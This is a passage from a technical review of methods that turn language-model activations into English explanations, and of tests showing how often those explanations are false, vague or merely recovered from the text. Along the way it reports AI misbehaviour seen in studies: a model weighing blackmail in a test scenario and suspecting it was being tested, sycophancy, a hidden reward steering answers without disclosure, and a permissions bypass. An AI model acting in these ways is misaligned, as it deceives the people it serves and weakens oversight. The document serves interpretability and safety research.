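Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations needed by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighboring tokens and explaining the average. Averaging works for information present throughout a passage, because the details specific to each token partly cancel. When the target model had invented a fact or a status report, explanations of averages revealed the invention more often than explanations of single tokens, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented text. Secret words showed up mostly at the start of the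 assistant's reply, so averaging over more tokens made them harder to find.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor turns any text into a vector, so a researcher can edit an explanation and see how the change affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit many times, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had already planned the line's last word.

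To test this, they

1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation
2. ran both the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor
3. subtracted the first result from the second to get a vector Δ
4. added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break, after scaling it:

h ← h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

This is norm-matched injection, as in an Activation Oracle, except that α sets the strength. Suppose h = (6, 8), which has norm 10, and the reconstructor returns (7, 5) for the original explanation and (4, 9) for the edited one. Then Δ = (−3, 4), which has norm 5. With α = 0.5, the formula adds (−3, 4) to h, and the activation becomes (3, 12). The reconstruction (7, 5) is not very close to h, but any error shared by both reconstructions cancels in the subtraction.

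With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were now "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count only about half of the attempts as successful, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in reconstruction.

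Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The result shows that the reconstructor can turn a plain-English edit into a vector that steers the model. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the edited text repeats the word "mouse" many times, and a vector that only made "mouse" more probable would have much the same effect. If the edit had given the model a new plan for a couplet, you would expect the model to produce a word that rhymes with "grab it", which "mouse" does not.

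A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and added the average of the resulting vectors at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with random vectors. Every answer was still a number.

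The edit doesn't mention odd numbers, so the vector can't have worked just by making the edit's words more probable. The model apparently used the information about the reward to choose its answer. The experiment is also some evidence against a private code, since the reconstructor seems to use "reward" and "penalty" in their ordinary senses.

However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and the size of the reward, and it didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model. Random vectors are also a fairly weak comparison. A vector computed from two prompts, one about a reward and one about a penalty, might have worked just as well without any explanation of the model's activation. A stricter test would make the same edit to an explanation of an unrelated activation. If that vector steered the model equally well, the original success would be little evidence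 that the explanation was accurate. Even a perfect result would support only the edited claim, not the rest of the explanation.

### Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and described it in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). The name comes from machine translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should stay close to the original. Chalnev used Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters for both models. Instead of Claude's summaries, the warm start used about 50,000 examples like those for Activation Oracles, with questions about behavior and predictions of surrounding text. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions per activation.

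The reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8. When Chalnev compared each reconstruction with 1,000 activations, the closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. The descriptions were still often wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. A description can apparently identify its activation even if its details are false.

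Chalnev also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations, taken from the last token:

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
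| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe scored higher every time. The failure on language was partly because the training text was all in English, and adding text in other languages raised the score to 78.5%. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation perfectly, but the correct digit appeared in only 52% of the descriptions. In the rest, the verbalizer left it out or got it wrong.

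Chalnev concludes that the training rewards guessing the original text more than describing the activation. One proposed remedy is to use a reconstructor that isn't a copy of the target model, since a copy can especially easily reconstruct the activation from a guess at the text.

### Oracle Lens and readouts of longer phrases

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) changes the reconstructor in a different way. It starts from the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each token, the lens finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. The lens can only show single tokens, so when a model is considering blackmail, it shows "black".

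The template lens extends this to about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before it would appear. The average activation at the end of these passages, after some statistical corrections, is the word's template. The words don't have to be single tokens, so this method can read "blackmail". But someone has to choose them in advance, which isn't practical for longer phrases.

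The oracle lens removes this restriction. A reconstructor first learns to turn phrases into template vectors, and its weights then stay fixed. A second model, the oracle, learns by reinforcement to propose phrases whose vectors t₁, t₂ and so on can rebuild the activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₀t₁₀, with no weight below zero

In the main examples, the oracle proposes ten phrases of four tokens each. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read a scenario in which an AI system could blackmail an executive, the phrases for an unremarkable word in an email's closing line included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". For a piece of faulty code, they included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

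In an NLA, the reconstructor keeps learning, so it can adapt to false claims if the verbalizer makes them consistently. The oracle lens prevents this by fixing the reconstructor beforehand. Gurnee and coauthors suspect that its explanations therefore contain fewer made-up claims, but they report no measurement of this. Fixing the reconstructor also makes the reconstruction less complete, and it explains 31% of the variance. That figure isn't directly comparable with an NLA's FVE, because they first rescaled the activations so that all directions vary equally.

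In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) avoid training additional models. Their Concept Lens takes a token such as "black" from an existing lens and has the target model complete it into a phrase, such as "black hole", using the original prompt as context. It then computes a vector for each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation. They tested it on 2,400 prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as "black hole" in a question whose answer is "event horizon". On average, the concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of prompts, depending on which lens supplied the first token, compared with 21.7% for the template lens.

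Finding the right phrase was harder than recognizing it. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for at least 80% of prompts in every model. The evidence about the activation comes from a phrase's rank, and from experiments in which swapping one concept's vector for another changed the model's answer accordingly. The presence of a plausible phrase in the list isn't evidence, because the candidates come partly from the prompt.

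### From an NLA to an Activation Oracle

Users can't choose what an NLA's explanation covers, so it may leave out what they want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to turn the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 into an Activation Oracle by fine-tuning it on Pan and colleagues' question-answer data. They started from versions of the verbalizer at four stages of NLA training. All four oracles did better than one that started from Opus 4.6 itself, so the verbalizer had learned something useful about reading activations in general.

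The benefit didn't grow steadily with more reinforcement learning, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did best. A simpler preparation, much like the context prediction in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, often worked as well and takes less compute than training an NLA. But after two or three million examples of this preparation, the oracle sometimes tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

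Rewording a question could move any of these oracles' scores by 10 percentage points in either direction, and all of the oracles confidently invented answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned on only one narrow dataset, so Bauer and colleagues may still be right that NLAs are a better starting point when combined with more varied questions. For now, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider an NLA the most practical way to build an oracle.

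## Does the answer come from the activation or from somewhere else?

A verbalizer can correctly answer a question about an activation without revealing anything the target model inferred, because the answer may have come from one of three other sources.

| Where the answer came from | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The input text, recovered from the activation | A model has been doing modular arithmetic and is about to write "Wait". The verbalizer reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, which it could guess from the preceding words. | Keep the words the same while the model's state differs, or ask a reader who has only the text |
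| The verbalizer's own knowledge | The activation represents Italy, and the verbalizer supplies the euro. | Ask about facts that only one of the two models has learned |
| Cues in the question | Someone asks whether a model is hiding information about organ harvesting. The verbalizer says yes because the question suggests it. | Ask the same question without an activation, or with one from an unrelated text |

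The sources can also combine. In the example about Italy, the verbalizer first has to recover the country from the activation.

Text inversion is the hardest of these to rule out, because the verbalizer does read the activation. But its answer isn't privileged information, since anyone with the text could have given the same answer.

Denamganaï works out which facts could be privileged at all. A model's weights and the text together determine its activations, so someone who knew the weights could compute everything the activations contain:

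I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ)

Here Y is the fact in question, H is the activations for all the tokens so far, T is the text and θ is the weights. I is how much information one variable gives about another. For someone who doesn't know the weights, H can give more information than T, but only about facts that depend on the weights, such as a habit the model learned in fine-tuning or how easily a hint sways it.

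A copy of the target model is an unusually strong text-only reader because it has the same weights, so it computes the same activations when it reads the text. That may be why a model that Bauer and colleagues trained on the preceding text did about as well as an oracle.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues went back to the factual questions that earlier researchers had used to test Patchscopes and LatentQA, such as which currency a country uses. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the input phrase and the question as ordinary text, with no activations. They compared its answers with those of a Patchscope and a LatentQA verbalizer (LIT) built from the same model, then repeated the experiment with Ministral-8B-Instruct. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of facts:

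| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, despite having many attempts at each question. LIT tied with the text-only model overall in Llama, but it was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

Given the tie, we can't use these questions to tell whether a verbalizer extracts anything beyond the phrase itself. The tie doesn't mean that LIT ignored the activations, since they were its only source of information about the phrase.

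Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion alone could produce such scores. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They used these models to reconstruct the phrases from the factual test, then gave the reconstructions and the questions to an ordinary Llama model. When the reconstructions used activations from every token, the average accuracy was 0.64, the same as with the original text.

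A single activation preserves less of the text. Answers from the better of two inversion models averaged about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. But when Li and colleagues restricted Patchscopes to one source layer and one target layer, its average fell to about 0.1. Text inversion could therefore explain most of these methods' performance on the test, though the experiment can't show that the verbalizers work this way.

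### What if only one model knows the answer?

Using a verbalizer from a different model family would seem a natural way to separate the two models' knowledge, but it didn't work well enough to be informative. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored at most 0.20 on any kind of fact. They instead taught the target model new facts with the original PersonaQA, which has three versions:

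- In the original version, people's attributes fit their names, so someone with a Japanese name is likely to come from Japan.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled mixes up the attributes, as Karvonen and colleagues' later version does.
- PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented names and invented attributes, such as countries and foods that don't exist.

As in the later test, only the target model learned from the biographies, and the verbalizer had to answer questions about the people in them. The table averages Llama's results over six attributes.

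| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the original version, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to LIT's training in giving short answers, since the text-only model often ran past the 20-token limit. Results on the shuffled version support their doubt that the answers come from the target. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. Patchscopes' 12% comes mostly from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and it had many attempts.

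The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret because the target model had learned the facts, but the verbalizer had never been trained on the words it needed to name them. When Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizer on a larger set of fantasy biographies, LIT's average accuracy rose to 24%, about the same as a linear probe's.

They then did the reverse, keeping the verbalizer trained on the fantasy world but taking the activations from the original Llama model, which had not been trained on it. A verbalizer that reported only what this target model had learned would have scored zero. LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%, so judging by these averages, it made no difference whether the target had learned the facts. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the invented words can only have come from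 the verbalizer.

Karvonen and colleagues showed that verbalizers don't always fail in this way. Their oracles scored above chance on their own version of the shuffled test. The oracles also sometimes named a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at without writing it. The word was not in the prompt, and only the activations could show which of the possible words it was. The oracles' training was far more varied than that of Li and colleagues' verbalizers, which may explain the difference.

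There is separate evidence that activations contain this kind of information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares five models, each with its own secret word, while they process identical text. Linear probes could tell the models apart. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the weights. But a probe could recognize a model by some other trace of its fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that the word itself is easy to read.

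### Same words, different state

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda designed several tests in which recovering the nearby words wouldn't help. They used the oracles Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models.

One test used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area. The researchers let the model reason about both versions and collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning about either version. The oracle received only the activations for one phrase and had to classify whether the model was missing information. It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and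 when the problem was complete, it still answered 59% of the time that information was missing.

This is strong evidence that the oracle's answers depended mainly on the phrase. It is weaker evidence that the oracle failed to read something in the activations, because they may not have encoded the fact that information was missing. A linear probe on the same activations would have helped to show whether they did. Even if the oracle had passed the test, it could have done so by recovering earlier text, because attention can carry "floor area" forward into the activations for a later phrase.

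In an arithmetic test, the oracle had to predict the model's answer just before the model wrote it. It kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. The correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but the researchers didn't check.

The sycophancy test used moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B changed its answer to agree with the user, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user's view. Given the activations for the whole response, the oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training examples, so its score is probably too high. The test had only ten prompts of each kind. If each prompt counts as one observation, the margin of error on the oracle's score is roughly ±0.25.

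The oracle did better when asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. When Jakkli and colleagues excluded cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

They then edited the reasoning before ". Wait," so that the model would change its mind for a different reason. The activations they gave the oracle still came from the words ". Wait,". In one example, the model checks that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checks the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared just before ". Wait,". Across the 15 edited examples, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that point. The oracle was therefore using information in the activations that wasn't in the words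 ". Wait,", but it may have recovered only a few words of the earlier text.

### Asking without an activation

Qwen3-32B has learned about several topics that are politically sensitive in China but often denies them or refuses to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the model's oracle whether the model was hiding anything in its answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle distinguished sensitive from harmless topics every time.

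However, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well on most prompts. The oracle even revealed censored information more readily when it received no activations at all. It was itself a copy of Qwen, so it had already learned the facts, and its training as an oracle had apparently made it less likely to withhold them. Without these comparisons, its answers would have looked like strong evidence that it could read a model's hidden knowledge from activations.

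The oracles did show some ability that the text can't explain. Jakkli and colleagues steered the model with a vector for pirates, at a strength so low that the output barely changed. A language model that read the output didn't detect the steering, but the oracle did, so this information must have come from the activations. However, a vector added on purpose may be easier to detect than the information that activations normally contain.

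Oracles also beat a text-only model at predicting the tokens before and after a stretch of reasoning, a task close to their training. On multiple-choice questions with four possible reasons for a change of mind, the oracle was right 66% of the time and a text-only model 47%. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Were the oracles really near chance?

Bauer and colleagues argue that the near-chance results are largely due to how answers are scored. Oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question, so accuracy misses differences in how strongly they favor that answer. Suppose "Yes" scores 1 point below "No" whenever the model is being sycophantic and 3 points below whenever it isn't. The oracle answers "No" every time and is right in half the cases, although its scores separate the two groups perfectly. On Bauer and colleagues' own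 sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83.

But Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy figures, 0.60 for the whole response and 0.55 for predicting which answer the model would choose, are already AUCs, so a poor threshold can't explain them. Other differences between the two tests might explain the gap. Jakkli and colleagues used the 32-billion-weight model, while Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. Jakkli and colleagues also chose reasoning that never mentions the user's opinion, and Bauer and colleagues describe no such restriction. If the reasoning in their test sometimes mentions that opinion, an oracle could get a high AUC through text inversion. The small number of prompts in the earlier test could also account for much of the gap.

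Bauer and colleagues also object that oracles need activations from more tokens, because the oracles' answers about abandoned reasoning were much better with 50 tokens than with one. This is a reasonable criticism of the tests that used a few words around "Wait", and perhaps of the test that used short neutral phrases. It doesn't apply to the sycophancy result of 0.60, because the oracle received the whole response in that test.

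The scoring problem might affect the test with identical phrases, because an oracle could give the same answer twice with different confidence. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on the similar test in AObench with their new training recipe, so the weakness that Jakkli and colleagues found is at least partly fixable.

### Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation of a model's behavior should help people predict what the model will do in slightly different circumstances. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with a system called CHIVE, which looks for surprising behavior and runs experiments to find its causes:

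1. Sample 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt, sample 30 new responses and measure how often the behavior still occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. Have a judge model check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

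In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() · max) + min

The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

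The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The labels therefore depend on the model's measured behavior rather than on anyone's explanation of it.

Another model then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table shows the AUC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

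| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also varied the number of requests and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but neither helped.

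The predictors did use the tools, and sometimes benefited. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's explanations didn't mention this limitation of MiniLM, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The lower estimate was more accurate, because Gemma kept recommending the same kind of model.

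In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, and it entered the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, its prediction had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

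The NLA's explanations usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, the explanation included this connection for only three. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. This difference is real, but the transcript already contained nearly all of the same information, so adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by just 0.001.

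By contrast, these tools have succeeded on models with implanted secrets. A secret word is easy to notice in an oracle's answer because it appears nowhere in the text. When an ordinary part of the prompt causes a behavior, nothing in the tool's output makes that part stand out.

In a post about *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues discuss what the result means for Anthropic, which uses such tools in safety reports on its models. Most behaviors in the test are simple, like coding mistakes, and anyone with access to the model could just run the edited prompt. The safety reports cover more sophisticated behavior and often describe what a model believed. A statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief. The researchers think causal claims based on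 these tools should count only as suggestive evidence, and they recommend separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript.

Verbalizers could be defended as better for suggesting explanations than for checking them. To test this, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an NLA. They described each behavior without its cause to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. The NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for each behavior and model. The NLA may still have helped to choose among the guesses, which is the task that CHIVE tests.

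CHIVE also provided a new test of whether models have privileged access to themselves. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned, from equal numbers of examples, to predict how prompt edits would change its own behavior and the other's. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. This conflicts with the finding by Li, Guo and colleagues that the same two models had an advantage in predicting themselves when the only edit was to remove a hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviors are so varied.

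### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï borrowed a method from emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop a shared language. In a typical experiment, a speaker describes something and a listener has to pick it out from several candidates. Here the NLA's verbalizer is the speaker, and it describes an activation without access to the candidates.

For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short, true description of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had to pick the true description using either the NLA's explanation or the transcript up to the token the activation came from.

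Some false accounts give themselves away, so Denamganaï also measured how well the judge did with an explanation from the wrong conversation. The final score is the share of the remaining distance to perfection that the right evidence covers:

gain = (AUC − AUC with the wrong evidence) / (1 − AUC with the wrong evidence)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge had an AUC of 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one. That gain of 0.052 is 12% of the largest possible gain, 0.437. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain was 26% of the largest possible. With the transcript, it was nearly 100% for both models. An Activation Oracle's answer gave 19% on Gemma, and the logit lens gave at most 7% on either model.

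The explanations were much better for recognizing which conversation an activation came from. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge's AUC for Qwen was 0.857. This fits how NLAs are trained, since the reconstructor needs information that distinguishes one activation from others, and no part of the training compares a true description with a false one of the same activation.

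The transcript is enough to check all of these accounts, and no explanation can add information about such facts. Denamganaï therefore added a test where activations could have an advantage. Without a hint, Qwen answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, but it switches to "D" when the prompt says that a Stanford professor prefers D. In the control, the professor prefers B and Qwen still answers "B". Both transcripts contain a hint and a matching answer, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

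A judge who knows the subject could cheat by assuming the hint mattered whenever it pointed to a wrong answer. This shortcut alone gave an AUC of 0.82 on MMLU questions. To remove it, Denamganaï also computed scores using only cases in which every hint was wrong. No method of reading the NLA's explanations gained more than 8%, and none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

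Yet the activations did contain information about the hint's effect. Linear probes distinguished the two situations with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on the MMLU questions. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labeled examples of this distinction, while the NLA had to describe the activation without being directed to it. Denamganaï also read the explanations at only one token, just before the answer. The Activation Oracle didn't help either, but its only instruction was "Describe this text." Asking it directly about the hint would have been a fairer test.

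### Tasks that defeat readers of the text

If reading the text is usually enough, the most informative tests are those where it isn't. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) released nine tasks about a model's chain of thought. Most are about the model's future actions, the effect of an intervention, or how typical a response is for the model. An earlier version, *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* (2026), had five tasks, including predicting when the model will stop reasoning and estimating how much its answers would vary if it had to answer immediately.

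These tasks are objective because the correct answers come from the model's behavior, but they are very hard to do by reading the chain of thought. In *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), both human reviewers and leading language models with optimized prompts often did no better than chance. Methods trained on examples of a particular task can do much better.

Linear probes are therefore the standard that a verbalizer has to meet here, and the oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on these tasks only matched them. Matching a probe on a task that human readers fail doesn't prove that an oracle uses more than the text, because training can also teach a model to notice patterns of wording that people miss. This is a good reason to test methods based on word frequencies, as *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* does. A stricter control would train a copy of the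 target model on the same examples with only the text as input. If the oracle did better than this copy, it would have got something from the activations that the copy couldn't get from the text.

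## How often are the explanations false, vague or incomplete?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran an NLA on a passage that gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, and also included the names Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names are confabulations, specific claims that the context doesn't support.

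Other explanations are too vague to be wrong. One NLA explanation, for a transcript from a test of Claude Opus 4.6's factual honesty, included the phrase "careful evaluation of multiple sources", which fits almost any answer to a factual question. Explanations also leave things out. In a test that gives Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of this suspicion in the explanations of the neighboring tokens.

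Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. A verbalizer that produces only vague explanations makes few false claims, so a low rate of false claims is a good result only if the explanations are also specific.

### Themes are more reliable than details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the NLA's claims about that text. Haiku rated as plausible 64% of the claims about the text's theme, 28% of the claims that named an entity, and 24% of the claims about details. Zhang and Turner quote these figures in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*.

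Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the NLA generated the false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of a real chronicle of the period.

True claims recurred more often than false ones, presumably because the verbalizer tends to invent different details each time. The researchers measured this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for their themes and put more weight on a detail if it appears at several tokens. But this wouldn't catch an error that the verbalizer makes every time. For example, after one of Zhang and Turner's altered warm starts, every explanation ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage.

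The reconstructor is a weaker check. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

### Do explanations get less accurate during training?

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should make explanations more accurate. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in the Claude NLAs, and it seems to rise in smaller open models.

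Lek and colleagues tested the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text up to the token in question. The text contradicted or did not support 92.6% of claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang and Turner trained their own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and used a different judge, but got much the same result, with only 7.6% of claims judged plausible.

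The explanations were still informative. From an explanation alone, the judge could pick the real continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In a harder test, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge a question with a different answer for each. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess, with a 50% chance of being correct. With the right explanation, the probability that it gave the correct answer rose to between 60% and 67% before reinforcement learning, and to between 68% and 82% late in training (geometric means, calculated from the reported gains).

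Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three models with the standard recipe and measured them during training. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects, such as repetition and contradictions, rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise steadily over a training run will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Much of the rise in the index also comes from writing defects, which increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to around 1.5, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points.

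Zhang and Turner saw a larger decline, from 21% plausible claims after the warm start to the final 7.6%. In the NLA they initialized with false summaries, the share rose, but only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Reinforcement learning evidently does little to make explanations more truthful, and can make them less so. The target models, training texts and judges were all different, so it isn't clear why the Claude NLAs didn't show the same decline.

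### Why the objective allows false claims

The reconstruction loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. For example, the wrong name "Kristopher Ellis" may help to convey that a man's real name is coming up.

The loss can also fail to reward true information, which Lek and colleagues illustrate with an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Suppose an explanation correctly says that the activation is horizontal, which rules out the last two. The reconstructor has to return one vector u of norm 1, and its expected squared error is

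½ ‖(1, 0) − u‖² + ½ ‖(−1, 0) − u‖² = 2

whichever u it chooses, because getting closer to one candidate means getting further from the other. Without any explanation, the expected error is also 2. The explanation has halved the number of possibilities and earns nothing for it.

In general, the lowest error the reconstructor can reach is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. True information lowers this error only if it makes the average longer. Training therefore does little to encourage a correct partial description when a specific guess would lengthen the average more.

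Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 has turned it into (0.55, 0.5). Without the explanation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about equally plausible, and the best estimate lies between them, at roughly (0.48, 0.41). With the explanation "horizontal", the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls from 0.44 to 0.01, so the true but partial description now earns a reward.

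The reward combines the errors at many noise levels, because the extremes are uninformative. With almost no noise, the reconstructor doesn't need the explanation, and with almost nothing but noise, the task is the same as in an ordinary NLA. This table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support:

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained, standard recipe | Flow-NLA |
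|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

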